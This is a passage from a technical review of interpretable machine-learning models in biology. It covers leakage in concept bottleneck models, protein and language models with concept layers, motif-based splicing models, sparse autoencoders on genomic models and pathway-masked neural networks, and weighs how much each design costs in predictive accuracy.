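$$\frac{\text{independent bottleneck}}{\text{standard model}} \le 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept noise a tenth of the answer noise, the bottleneck's excess error is at most a tenth of the standard model's. If the two kinds of noise are equal, the bound rises to about a half. But the analysis assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, so it leaves out the main danger in biology, which is that an important concept has not been named.

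A concept layer can also discard information that would mislead the model. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model then misclassified 62.7% of the photographs and the joint model 48.2%. Biological data also contain misleading signals, such as the laboratory batch a cell came from, but a concept layer helps only if the concepts are free of those signals.

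### How a concept score can smuggle in the label

Labels for the concepts don't stop a unit from carrying something else as well. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a unit may predict its concept well without encoding only that concept. Suppose a model must predict whether a protein is heat-stable, and its only concept is zinc binding, which in this invented dataset has nothing to do with stability. Four kinds of protein are equally common, and the unit gives them these scores:

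| Binds zinc | Heat-stable | Score of the zinc unit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit's score predicts the zinc label correctly every time. The score also determines stability, and a small network can learn to predict stability from it. The soft score carries one bit of information about stability, even though the true zinc label carries none.

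Joint training favors this. A unit that always gave the correct zinc answer a probability of 0.9 would have a concept loss of 0.105 nats. The smuggling unit's average loss is 0.164 nats, which is 0.059 higher. But smuggling can reduce the loss on the stability label from 0.693 nats, the level of a coin toss, to almost zero, so it lowers the total loss for any $\lambda$ below about 12. If the scores were closer together, say 0.90 and 0.89, it would lower the total loss for any $\lambda$ up to about 120. Koh and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds.

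In sequential training, the answer loss never reaches the concept predictor, so training doesn't reward it for encoding extra information in its scores. The scores can still leak such information, though. A protein that resembles zinc binders but isn't one might get a zinc-binding score of 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the resemblance itself may be related to stability. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that learned concept scores contain information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies only partly work.

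The simplest test for leakage is to round the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach $f$. In the example, accuracy on stability drops from 100% to 50%. Another test replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should improve accuracy if each unit represents the concept it is named after. In the x-ray models of Koh and colleagues, correcting two concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model trained with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, substituting the true concepts slightly increased the error. The replacement test can't prove leakage by itself, since $f$ may also do badly on true concepts because it never trained on them.

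Independent training gives stronger protection because its $f$ learns from true concept values and so can't learn a hidden code. By this standard, the accuracy loss on birds relative to the standard model is 6.5 percentage points, rather than the joint model's 2.4, and there is still no loss on x-rays. Some of the joint model's advantage on birds may be legitimate, because its attribute error was also slightly lower than the independent model's (3.1% against 3.4%). But the zinc example shows that good concept accuracy can't rule out leakage.

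Information theory gives a direct measure of leakage. In the notation used earlier, the leakage of unit $j$ is $I(\hat{c}_j; X \mid c_j)$, the information its score holds about the input once the true concept is known. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that encourages each unit to keep only information relevant to its own concept. According to Panousis and Marcos (2026) in *Clarity*, Havasi and colleagues (2022) instead gave the model a separate side channel, which puts the concept units under less pressure to carry extra information but makes the model a partial black box.

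### Accurate answers from wrong concepts

Panousis and Marcos tested how far a model's accuracy can diverge from the correctness of its concepts. They used the same bird photographs, this time with all 312 attributes and separate labels for each photograph, and a set of scene photographs with 102 attributes. They obtained concept scores in two ways. The first used a predictor trained on the attribute labels. The second used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to measure how similar each image is to each attribute's name. Many recent concept models use the second method because it needs no attribute labels.

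CLIP's attribute scores for birds were barely better than chance, ranking a true attribute above a false one about 55% of the time, but the classifiers built on them were still accurate. Panousis and Marcos used an $\ell_1$ penalty, an $\ell_0$ penalty or random (Bernoulli) gates to switch off most of the concepts for each image. The table gives the bird results for the larger version of CLIP. Precision is the share of active concepts that are truly present, and the counts of active concepts are calculated from the published sparsity.

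| Source of scores | Method | Species correct | Active concepts per image | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | $\ell_0$ | 83.2% | 51 | 15% |
| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18% |
| CLIP similarity | $\ell_1$ | 68.8% | 8 | 18% |
| Trained predictor | $\ell_0$ | 80.0% | 49 | 34% |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 54% |
| Trained predictor | $\ell_1$ | 77.3% | 18 | 47% |

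The most accurate model used about 51 concepts per photograph, of which roughly eight were correct. The two birds shown in the paper have 28 and 30 true attributes out of 312, so if they are typical, random picks would have a precision of 9% or 10%. Errors in the attribute labels lower every precision in the table, but both sources of scores are checked against the same labels.

Correct concepts did not always reduce accuracy, though. With 11 to 14 active concepts, the trained predictor was slightly more accurate than CLIP and had three times the precision. CLIP was more accurate only with about 50 active concepts, where it led by 3.2 points. Panousis and Marcos chose each model's activation threshold to balance accuracy, sparsity and precision, so the table doesn't show the highest accuracy each method can reach.

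Wrong concepts can still support right answers. Each CLIP score is a linear projection of the image's dense embedding, and 312 projections retain much of that 768-entry vector, whatever words are attached to them. Panousis and Marcos also trained the gates only on the classification task, so the choice of active concepts can itself encode the species. Choosing 51 concepts out of 312 can carry nearly 200 bits, far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species.

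To penalise such models, Panousis and Marcos propose a score called Clarity, the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/\text{sparsity} + 1/\text{precision} + 1/\text{accuracy}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one part is low. The most accurate model scores 0.33, and the trained predictor with Bernoulli gates scores 0.72. In a study, 50 participants each looked at the active concepts for 30 images and judged whether the model had classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity and at 0.94 with precision alone, but tended to be lower for more accurate models.

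Panousis and Marcos also warn about the usual measure of concept accuracy, which is the share of all concept predictions that are right. The most accurate bird model scores 78.5% on this measure, but a model that predicted that every attribute was absent would score about 90%, because a typical photograph lacks about 90% of the attributes. Protein annotations would have the same problem, because each protein has only a few of the thousands of possible functions.

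### A protein language model with 718 named concepts

Ismail and colleagues put a concept layer into a masked protein language model and trained versions from 24 million to 3 billion parameters. The network takes a protein with some amino acids hidden and estimates 718 named concepts, one per unit. A separate part of the network produces an "unknown" embedding for everything the concepts don't cover. A linear decoder combines the two and scores each possible amino acid at the hidden positions. In simplified form, the score of amino acid $a$ at position $t$ is

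$$s_{a,t} = \sum_{j=1}^{718} w_{ja}\,\hat{c}_j + v_a \cdot u_t + b_a$$

where $u_t$ is the unknown embedding. Because the decoder is linear, the weight $w_{ja}$ shows directly how strongly concept $j$ favours amino acid $a$. The second term has no such reading.

Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that removing the unknown embedding would reduce performance unacceptably. The formula suggests that this is because only $u_t$ can distinguish one position from another. Properties such as net charge or molecular function belong to a whole protein, so they contribute the same amount at every position. A decoder given only these properties would make the same prediction everywhere. That prediction would be little better than one based on overall amino-acid frequencies, which is equivalent to an even choice among about 18 amino acids.

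Classification requires less of a concept layer because the model gives only one answer for the whole input. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) report in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that text classifiers with a concept layer are competitive with black-box models and sometimes outperform them.

The protein model's training loss has three parts: the error on hidden amino acids, the error on the concepts, and an orthogonality loss. The orthogonality loss discourages the unknown embedding from pointing in the same direction as the embedding of the named concepts, so that it won't duplicate them. But orthogonal vectors can still hold the same information. If the named part is $(c, 0)$ and the unknown part is $(0, c)$, they are orthogonal for every protein, yet both contain $c$. A low orthogonality loss therefore doesn't show that the unknown embedding is free of information about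 the named concepts.

Ismail and colleagues compared perplexity on 10,000 antibodies. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, or the number of equally likely amino acids that would give the same cross-entropy. At 150 million parameters, the concept model scored 3.20 with its side channel open, and the group's other models scored 2.62 to 2.97. The concept model's perplexity is 8% to 22% worse, a difference of 0.07 to 0.20 nats in cross-entropy. Its geometric mean probability for the correct amino acid is 31%, against 34% to 38% for the others.

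At 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the only comparison is with ESM-2, which another group trained on different data. Perplexity on antibodies depends heavily on how many antibodies a model has trained on, so a good score relative to ESM-2 is weak evidence about the concept layer's effect. The comparison at 150 million parameters comes closest to a matched baseline, and there the model with the concept layer predicts less accurately. Antibodies are also an unusual test because much of the molecule barely changes between antibodies, and most of the variation is in short loops that contact the target. An average over all positions could hide a larger drop in accuracy in those loops.

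The paper describes perplexity and downstream performance as "comparable to traditional masked protein language models". For downstream tasks, what this result means depends on which vector the predictor uses. A predictor fitted to the hidden states before the concept layer bypasses the bottleneck. One fitted to the 718 concept values would test the concepts. One fitted to both the concepts and the unknown embedding would mainly show that the two together have lost little information.

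There is better evidence that the named concepts influence the model's output, though they can't produce it alone. When Ismail and colleagues changed a concept's value and generated new proteins, the intended property changed three times as much as it did with the baselines.

### Measuring dependence on the side channel

Side channels are common in concept models. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* lists several designs that add unlabelled units to the layer or replace each concept's score with a longer vector, and observes that these changes improve performance but reduce interpretability. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that someone who corrects a concept by hand can't be sure of the effect, because the side channel may still carry the old value.

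Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They write the prediction as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\,p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid c, z)$$

where $z$ is the content of the side channel. In "bottleneck mode" they replace $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that doesn't depend on the input, for example the average over the training data. Only the concepts can then carry information about this particular $x$. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model makes the same prediction in both modes.

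The score needs a larger test set than Debot and Marra suggest. In their example, a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs has a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%. An interval as narrow as theirs would take some 4,600 inputs. Agreement can also be high simply because one answer is common. If a model predicts that 94% of proteins lack some function, a bottleneck mode that always predicts "no" agrees with it 94% of the time. Accuracy in bottleneck mode is harder to misread, particularly when compared with the accuracy of a trivial guess.

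Debot and Marra found that leading side-channel models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on the side channel. Adding a training penalty for any divergence between the two modes made the models substantially more interpretable and easier to correct by hand. *Automated Genomic Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models for Medical Robotics* (2025) uses a related penalty in a concept model for DNA sequences, pulling the predictions from the concepts towards those from the network's other features.

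A model may need its side channel even when the concepts fully determine the answer. In Debot and Marra's example, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear layer can compute this from the two concepts, so a model with a linear layer has to send the answer through the side channel. The same limit applies to the protein model of Ismail and colleagues, which uses a linear decoder so that each concept's weight is readable. If two properties make an amino acid more likely only when they occur together, the decoder can't represent the combination, and the unknown embedding has to supply it. A more flexible decoder might rely less on the unknown embedding, but it would be harder to interpret.

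### Later models and open side channels

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea to text. Ismail was also first author of the earlier protein model. The language model rebuilds each hidden state $h$ from two sums of concept vectors, one for concepts with labels ($\hat{k}$) and one for a much larger number of unknown concepts ($\hat{u}$). Only the rebuilt state $\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u}$ is used to predict the next word.

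Their comparison is better matched than the antibody test. For each of three sizes in two families of language model, they trained one version with the concept module and one without, using the same core network and data. The two versions had nearly the same average accuracy on five language benchmarks throughout training. They describe the penalty as a "fixed tax", meaning that it is small and stays roughly constant as the models grow.

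The way they train the unknown concepts makes a small penalty unsurprising. The target for $\hat{u}$ is $h - k_{\mathrm{true}}$, the hidden state minus the contribution of the concepts that the labels say are present. If the model gets both parts right,

$$\bar{h} = k_{\mathrm{true}} + (h - k_{\mathrm{true}}) = h$$

and the module passes on the original dense state without loss. The experiment shows that splitting a hidden state into named and unnamed parts is cheap. It doesn't show what the named part could predict alone.

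This model also replaces the orthogonality loss with a stricter penalty on the covariance between the named and unnamed parts. It would penalize the duplication in the $(c, 0)$ and $(0, c)$ example, but not every kind of duplication. For example, if $c$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then $c$ and $c^2$ have zero covariance, although $c^2$ shows whether $c$ is zero.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes a finished 8-billion-parameter model with about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 concepts learned without labels, and a residual for whatever remains. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the concept module supplies more than 84% of the contribution to each predicted word. That share appears to include the concepts learned without labels, which need their own tests of readability, as sparse autoencoder features do. The share also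 doesn't measure accuracy, since the remaining 16% or so could decide many predictions in which two words have similar scores.

*PLM-eXplain* (van Eck, Gogishvili and colleagues, 2026) divides a protein language model's embedding into a part that represents known biochemical properties and a residual part that keeps the rest of the predictive information. It reports no loss of accuracy in predicting which proteins are associated with extracellular vesicles (small packages that cells release), which contain helices that cross a membrane, and which tend to clump together. This result shows that dividing the embedding does little harm to accuracy when the residual is available.

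Removing the residual would probably affect the three tasks differently. Helices that cross a membrane are long runs of mostly water-repelling amino acids, so a classifier limited to named properties such as hydrophobicity could do well. Association with vesicles has less obvious causes, so a classifier without the residual would be more likely to lose accuracy on that task.

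## Motif layers in models of RNA and DNA

Each feature in a motif layer marks a particular place in the sequence, whereas a concept such as net charge describes a whole protein. On artificial RNA, models with motif layers have come close to black-box accuracy. On natural genes, a model with a motif layer is less accurate than a leading black box, although the two models also differ in ways other than the bottleneck.

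The regulation of RNA and DNA looks well suited to sparse features. A given six-base motif appears in about one of every 63 random stretches of 70 bases, so most such motifs are missing from most short sequences. Cells also have a limited supply of each protein, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so proteins occupy only a fraction of the sites they could bind. If a handful of bound sites determines the outcome, a model can ignore the rest of the sequence with little loss of accuracy. This reasoning is weaker where the outcome depends on how the RNA folds or on many weak signals.

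### Splicing of random exons

An exon is a segment that a cell can keep when it splices a transcript. Liao and colleagues built more than 300,000 versions of a small artificial gene with three exons. The versions differed only in an identifying barcode and the middle exon, a random string of 70 bases. The researchers put the genes into human HeLa cells and counted how often the cells kept that exon. This frequency, called percent spliced in (PSI), runs from 0 (always skipped) to 1 (always kept).

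Their network scores each exon with filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide along the sequence. One set of 28 filters can only push the prediction towards keeping the exon, and another set of 28 can only push it towards skipping. In each set, 20 filters cover six bases, about the length of a binding motif. The other eight cover 30 bases and also take in the RNA's predicted folding. The total strength of a set, and the prediction from both sets, are

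$$S = \sum_{j,t} \ln\big(1 + e^{(w_j * x)_t + \beta_{j,t}}\big)$$

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PSI}} = T\big(S_{\mathrm{incl}} - S_{\mathrm{skip}}\big)$$

where $(w_j * x)_t$ is the match between filter $j$ and the input at position $t$, $\beta_{j,t}$ is a learned adjustment for the position, and $T$ is a learned curve that turns the difference into a PSI. An L1 penalty keeps most of the strengths close to zero. Aragao, Zhu and colleagues, in *Inside an interpretable-by-design machine learning model*, a guide from the same group, count 20 features in the trained network, nine for inclusion and 11 for skipping.

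The model adds the strengths of the motifs, so a biologist can see how much each one contributed to a prediction. Adding them also limits what the model can compute. Suppose two binding sites overlap, so that only one protein can bind at a time, and each site alone adds three units towards inclusion. The correct total is three, but the model's total is six unless one of its long filters has learned the combination.

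This limit seems to have mattered little on random exons. Liao and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a transformer on the same data and describe their accuracy as comparable to that of their own model. Their main text gives no scores for the comparison, so the size of any loss is unclear. The recurrent network and transformer were off-the-shelf designs, and a black box built for splicing might have done better. However, their own model may not have been the most accurate version either, because among the settings that gave enough accuracy and sparsity, they chose the one whose strengths varied most smoothly along the exon.

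In an earlier study from the same group, *Novel Insights into RNA Splicing from Interpretable Machine Learning*, Sudarshan, Liao and Regev (2020) used a published assay in which cells splice RNA at one of two competing sites. A two-layer network with 24 filters predicted the share of splicing at one site with a root-mean-square error of 0.127. But the filters changed from one training run to the next, and most looked like artefacts. Sudarshan and colleagues therefore trained 30 networks on resampled data, grouped the filters that behaved alike, and kept one filter from each of the six resulting groups. All six closely matched the motifs of known splicing proteins.

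When they refitted the final layer on these six filters alone, the error rose to 0.137. They call this very little loss, and one percentage point is small for most purposes. But it is more than five times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 24-filter network already had a motif layer, so the loss came from requiring a short, reproducible list of motifs. In practice, this is close to what readability means, since a filter that disappears in the next training run can't have a stable biological meaning.

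### Two features that nobody had listed

Most filters in Liao and colleagues' later model matched known motifs, but two long skipping filters did not. One responded to stem loops, which form when two nearby stretches of RNA pair up and leave a loop between them. The other responded to long stretches with few guanines (G).

For the stem loops, Liao and colleagues broke the pairing in five exons by changing one base on one side of the stem or the other, and the cells kept each exon far more often. Making both changes restored the pairing, and splicing returned to about its original level. This rules out the sequence itself as the cause, because the double mutant has the original's shape but not its bases. For the stretches with few guanines, replacing a single C with a G increased inclusion in all four exons tested.

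A layer restricted to known protein motifs would have had no unit for either feature, which could have reduced accuracy because both strongly influenced the predictions. Liao and colleagues avoided this limitation by fixing only the lengths of their filters and letting training determine what the filters detect.

### From one fixed gene to the genome

The assay held everything except the middle exon constant. In natural genes, the splice sites, neighbouring introns and other exons also vary, and all can affect whether a cell keeps an exon. Holding them constant makes the remaining rules easier to learn but removes information that a model of natural genes would need.

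Liao and colleagues tested their network on published data from other genes and cell types, and report that it performed well. Each of those datasets was based on specific natural exons. To account for the new surroundings, they adjusted one number per dataset, the basal strength from which the filters push the prediction up or down. Across the genome, nearly every exon has different surroundings and would need its own value, which the network can't calculate because its input covers only the exon and ten bases on each side. The results on other datasets therefore support the rules it learned about exons, but they don't show that such a model could predict splicing throughout the genome.

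Cell type is a further difficulty because the amount of each binding protein differs between tissues, and Liao and colleagues trained on only one cell line. They suggest repeating the assay in other cell types. *Generative modeling for RNA splicing prediction and design* approaches tissue-specific splicing differently, using transformers that focus on the regulatory regions of natural genes.

### Known binding motifs in natural genes

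Gupta and colleagues work with whole genes, in which their model has to find the splice sites, the points where introns (the segments that splicing removes) begin and end. Besides the core signals at possible sites, the model uses estimates of where each of 79 human proteins binds, based on motifs that other researchers had derived from test-tube binding experiments. A final network, which they call the aggregator, combines the core signals with these estimates.

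The sparse layer passes only the strongest estimated binding sites to the aggregator, at most 0.18% of positions for an average protein. Training starts with a limit of 75% and multiplies it by 0.75 each time the model reaches a target accuracy, so it takes about 21 reductions to get to 0.18%. Lowering the limit gradually lets the other components adapt to having fewer sites.

A limit of 0.18% sounds severe, but with 79 proteins it still allows about one site for every seven bases. Gupta and colleagues worried that the aggregator might piece the original sequence back together from these sites and then learn an unreadable method of its own. They bound the information per base by

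$$\frac{H}{L} \le M\big[H_b(\delta) + \delta\,\eta\big]$$

where $M$ is the number of proteins, $\delta$ the share of positions that get through, $H_b(\delta)$ the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability, and $\eta$ the number of bits in each binding strength. With $M = 79$, $\delta = 0.0018$ and $\eta = 2$, the bound is 1.79 bits, only just below the 1.91 bits at which the layer could pass on the whole sequence. In practice it passes on less. A network that Gupta and colleagues trained to recover the sequence from the binding sites got 59% of the bases right, which they equate to 1.16 bits per base.

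With the fixed motifs, the model found 67.2% of splice sites when the cut-off was set so that the number of predicted sites equaled the number of real ones. The component for core signals found only about a quarter on its own. Gupta and colleagues then let the binding detectors change during training on splicing. Each adjusted detector's sites had to come from the top-scoring sites of its original motif, a pool twice as large as the number it would finally keep. They compared the variants using a faster training method that lowers accuracy by one or two points.

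| Binding detectors | Splice sites found |
|---|---|
| Fixed motifs | 65.3% |
| Neural detectors trained on test-tube binding, then frozen | 64.1% |
| Adjusted motifs, trained on splicing | 78.6% |

At the same sparsity, the model with adjusted motifs found 13 percentage points more of the splice sites. Much of the first version's shortfall therefore came from which sites it kept, not how many. Using a neural network for the detectors doesn't explain the gain, since the frozen neural detectors did no better than the fixed motifs. The number of proteins covered also matters. With fixed motifs for only 18 of them, the model found 56.8% of the splice sites.

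### Whether the adjusted motifs are still motifs

Tuning the detectors on the final task risks leakage, because the choice of which half of the candidate sites to keep can carry up to two bits per kept site, or about 28 bits per 100 bases.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the aggregator had learned a private code for the adjusted sites. They reduced every binding strength to present or absent, then fed the adjusted sites to an aggregator trained only on the fixed motifs. This aggregator had never seen the adjusted sites, so it can't have learned a code for them. Accuracy still rose from about 68% to about 71%, so some of the improvement must come from better sites of the original kind.

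However, the adjusted motifs do considerably better with their own aggregator. Judging by the other published figures, the two complete models differ by roughly ten points after this reduction, and the swap accounts for three of them. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the aggregator trained on the adjusted motifs makes better use of their strengths, but binary sites have no strengths. The remaining points could reflect real binding patterns that the other aggregator could not have learned, or leakage.

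Independent data suggest that at least part of the gain reflects real binding. Experiments on living cells show roughly where 18 of the proteins attach to RNA, and neither set of motifs was trained on those data. Gupta and colleagues measured how much better the adjusted motifs matched these locations, using detectors trained directly on the cell data as the upper limit. The adjusted motifs achieved about half of the possible improvement in exons but only a tenth in introns. However, matching one kind of binding measurement more closely does not guarantee better predictions, since the detectors trained on the cell data scored 50.3% at predicting splicing, against 56.8% for fixed motifs of the same 18 proteins.

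### How far the model trails SpliceAI

SpliceAI is a deep convolutional network that uses up to 10,000 bases of surrounding sequence and has no readable layer. On the standard test genes, it was more accurate than both models by Gupta and colleagues, who accept the lower accuracy in order to know which proteins their model relies on.

It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy gap with SpliceAI comes from the sparse layer, because SpliceAI also uses a different network to process distant sequence. When Gupta and colleagues replaced their aggregator with a convolutional network like SpliceAI's and kept the sparse layer, the predictions improved but the motifs became less accurate. Some of the gap therefore comes from the aggregator. The closest matched baseline would be their own model with unconstrained detectors and no sparse layer. They expected that such detectors might raise accuracy,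 but rejected them because the learned patterns would no longer correspond to known proteins.

The ranking changed on exons that arose recently in evolution, which humans splice but other mammals do not. Every model did much worse on these, but the interpretable models did moderately better than the others. One possible reason is that SpliceAI relies on patterns common in older exons. When Gupta and colleagues mutated sequences computationally, the splice sites themselves had the most influence on SpliceAI's predictions, and predicted protein-binding sites had no more influence than other positions. Restricting a model to binding sites could then help by preventing it from using a pattern that fails on new exons, much as a concept layer helped with birds on unfamiliar backgrounds. The test can't separate this explanation from the other differences between the models.

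### Limiting a model to ten features

In the splicing models, the kinds of feature available mattered at least as much as their number. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example in DNA. Its system fits several kinds of readable model, such as decision trees and sparse linear models, and keeps only the ten most important features in each. The features may be single bases at fixed positions, counts of short patterns, or small calculations, proposed by a language model, over the sequence.

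One task was to identify which segments of mouse DNA first regain a chemical mark after a drug that blocks it is washed out. With ten features each, the best readable model had an AUC of 0.87 on held-out segments, while models limited to bases at fixed positions reached only 0.64. The signal is the density of CpG (a C followed by a G) across a 200-base window. That feature alone scored 0.84, but no small set of positions can represent it.

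Researchers already knew that CpG density matters here, so the language model might have reproduced prior knowledge. But a sparse linear model that used none of its suggestions also selected CpG density, as did a second run in which Saveliev and colleagues withheld the names of the proteins and the mark and asked for recovery time instead.

In another task, the models had to use 101 bases of sequence to recognise places where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses. Fixed positions worked well here because the important bases lie at set distances from the pause. All the ten-feature models had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.96.

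Saveliev and colleagues describe their compact models as competitive with a convolutional network trained on the same sequences. The comparison uses the same data but different types of model. It also covers questions that can largely be answered with a few features, where sparsity should reduce accuracy least.

### Sparse autoencoders on DNA and RNA models

Researchers have also fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to trained models of DNA and RNA, but have mostly checked what the features match rather than how well the features predict.

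*Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applies TopK SAEs to the early layers of Borzoi, which predicts gene activity and related signals from DNA. The features correspond to the motifs of proteins that bind DNA or RNA, and to transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves around the genome. The abstract reports hundreds of significant patterns but no predictions made from the sparse features.

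In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) took a similar approach to HyenaDNA, a small language model of the human genome. They scored 8,192 features against individual bases and known binding sites on chromosome 14. When a matching feature was active, its base or site was usually present, but some matching features were inactive at many occurrences. These results provide little evidence for or against a loss of predictive accuracy. Several features may each cover some occurrences of a motif, so a probe could still detect it from their sum. Even a feature that matches a motif perfectly doesn't help predict a property that doesn't depend on that motif.

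*SAE-RNA* (Kim and Nam, 2026) compared the features of RiNALMo, a 650-million-parameter language model, with annotations of RNA structure. Some features fit their labels closely, but one labelled "stem helix" had only about half of its activity in stems. Kim and Nam present the method as exploratory and advise interpreting the results conservatively.

The software library *Genome-Factory* (2025) comes closer to testing prediction. It fits regressions from a DNA model's sparse features to outside measurements, such as the presence of a motif or an experimental result. Measuring how much sparsity reduces accuracy would also require a dense baseline. The paper calls its module an initial step, not a fully validated tool for discovery.

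The most prominent SAE in this area is the one that the company Goodfire and the Arc Institute released for Evo 2. Its features range from sites that guide splicing to the local structure of the encoded protein. According to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), the SAE expands 4,096 activations from layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter model into 32,768 features. That study considered both supervised probes and SAE features as ways to find DNA of security concern. It scored the probes on separate test data but selected and displayed the SAE features on the same dataset, so it describes those features only as candidate associations. Its results therefore can't be used to compare the accuracy of the two approaches.

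### Predicting harmful variants from Evo 2

Some of the most accurate predictions of whether a genetic variant causes disease also use Evo 2, but they rely on its dense embeddings rather than sparse features. *EVEE* (Pearce et al., 2026) trained a classifier on these embeddings. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 on more than 830,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database of human variants and their clinical significance, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data.

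Goodfire calls these predictions "interpretable-by-design" on its *Life Sciences* page, but their design differs from that of Liao and colleagues. Pearce and colleagues trained a second set of probes to estimate what each variant disrupts, such as a particular part of a protein, and turned those estimates into an explanation. The classifier doesn't compute its score from the estimates, so a correct score can come with a wrong explanation. The high accuracy shows how much information the dense embeddings contain, but not how much of it a readable layer would keep.

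Variants are hard for an SAE because changing one base may alter the model's activations only slightly. Subtracting the original sequence's features from the altered sequence's cancels the errors they share, but the top $k$ cutoff introduces a new difference when it drops a feature from only one of them. A fair test would use the same variants to fit the same kind of probe to the change in the dense activations and to the change in the sparse features.

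A different readable layer would be easier to test, because the data are already public. The dataset for *EVEE* lists about 4.25 million variants, each with its clinical significance, the classifier's score and roughly 4,900 other probe outputs. Researchers could train a new classifier on those outputs alone and compare it with the original. They would need to limit the new classifier to a few outputs per prediction, because 4,900 probes, if mostly linear, could together preserve nearly all of the dense embedding.

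## Networks wired according to biological pathways

In a pathway-masked network, a gene can affect the output only through the pathways that a database assigns it to. In most published tests, these networks are about as accurate as denser ones. Networks with the same number of random connections are usually just as accurate, which suggests that the number of connections affects accuracy more than their biological meaning does.

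### How a mask removes connections

A pathway is a series of molecular events that together carry out a process, such as repairing DNA. Besides the Gene Ontology, the usual sources for a mask are KEGG and Reactome, databases that list known pathways and the genes that take part in them. In the simplest design, one hidden unit stands for each pathway. Let $x$ hold one value per gene, $W$ the weights from genes to pathways, and $M$ the ones and zeros that mark the listed links, as in Deep GONet. With a strict mask, the pathway units compute

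$$y = f\big[(M \otimes W)^{\top} x + b\big]$$

where $\otimes$ again multiplies entry by entry, $b$ holds one constant per pathway and $f$ is a non-linear function such as tanh. Suppose there are three genes and two pathways. The first gene belongs to pathway A, the third to pathway B and the second to both:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This mask keeps four of the six weights. In larger networks, masks remove a much larger share. With 1,000 genes, 100 pathways and three pathways per gene, the mask keeps 3,000 of 100,000 weights, a 97% reduction.

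The network leaves out every gene that has no listed pathway. It also merges all the genes in a pathway into one number, so later layers don't receive information about which genes changed. Two genes that share no pathway can interact only in those later layers, after each has been merged with other genes.

### DCell and P-NET

DCell, one of the first of these networks, predicts how fast yeast cells grow from which of their genes are disabled. In *Developing the D-Cell*, Ideker describes it as a hierarchy of 2,526 cell subsystems, trained on several million genotypes, that predicts growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations. Each subsystem has between 20 and 1,075 neurons, according to *Modeling Structure in a Cell*, a set of notes on the model. Representing a subsystem with many neurons loses less information than using one, but the individual neurons are unnamed. *Using deep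 learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (2018) reports that 484 subsystems account for 80% of the importance for predicting growth.

Agreement with laboratory data doesn't show how much the wiring reduces accuracy. DrugCell, a later network of the same type, predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, report that DrugCell performed about as well as a black-box network of equal depth and sparsity.

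P-NET has a more direct comparison with dense networks. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained it on 1,013 prostate tumours to distinguish primary cancers from metastatic ones that resist treatment. Each gene has three inputs, for mutations, extra copies and deletions. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, count 9,229 genes and therefore 27,687 inputs. Each input connects only to its own gene's unit, so this layer has 27,687 weights, compared with about 256 million if every input were connected to every gene unit. The whole network has about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a dense network with the same units.

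P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93. Its average AUC was higher than that of a dense network with the same number of weights, 71,000, at every training size from 100 to 811 tumours, and the difference was statistically significant up to 500. But if the dense network connects every input to every unit in its first hidden layer, that layer can have only about two units. Elmarakeby and colleagues also tried a network with P-NET's layers and units but 14 million weights. It also did worse, but a network of that size can easily overfit when trained on about 800 tumours.

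P-NET's accuracy also doesn't depend entirely on its pathways. It makes a prediction after every hidden layer, including the gene layer, and averages the results. Some information therefore goes from the genes to the output without passing through any pathway unit.

### Separating sparsity from biology

A pathway network differs from a dense one in both the number of connections and their arrangement. To separate the two effects, researchers need a third network with as many connections as the pathway network, but placed at random. Comparing its accuracy with that of the dense network measures the effect of sparsity, and comparing it with that of the pathway network measures the effect of the biological arrangement.

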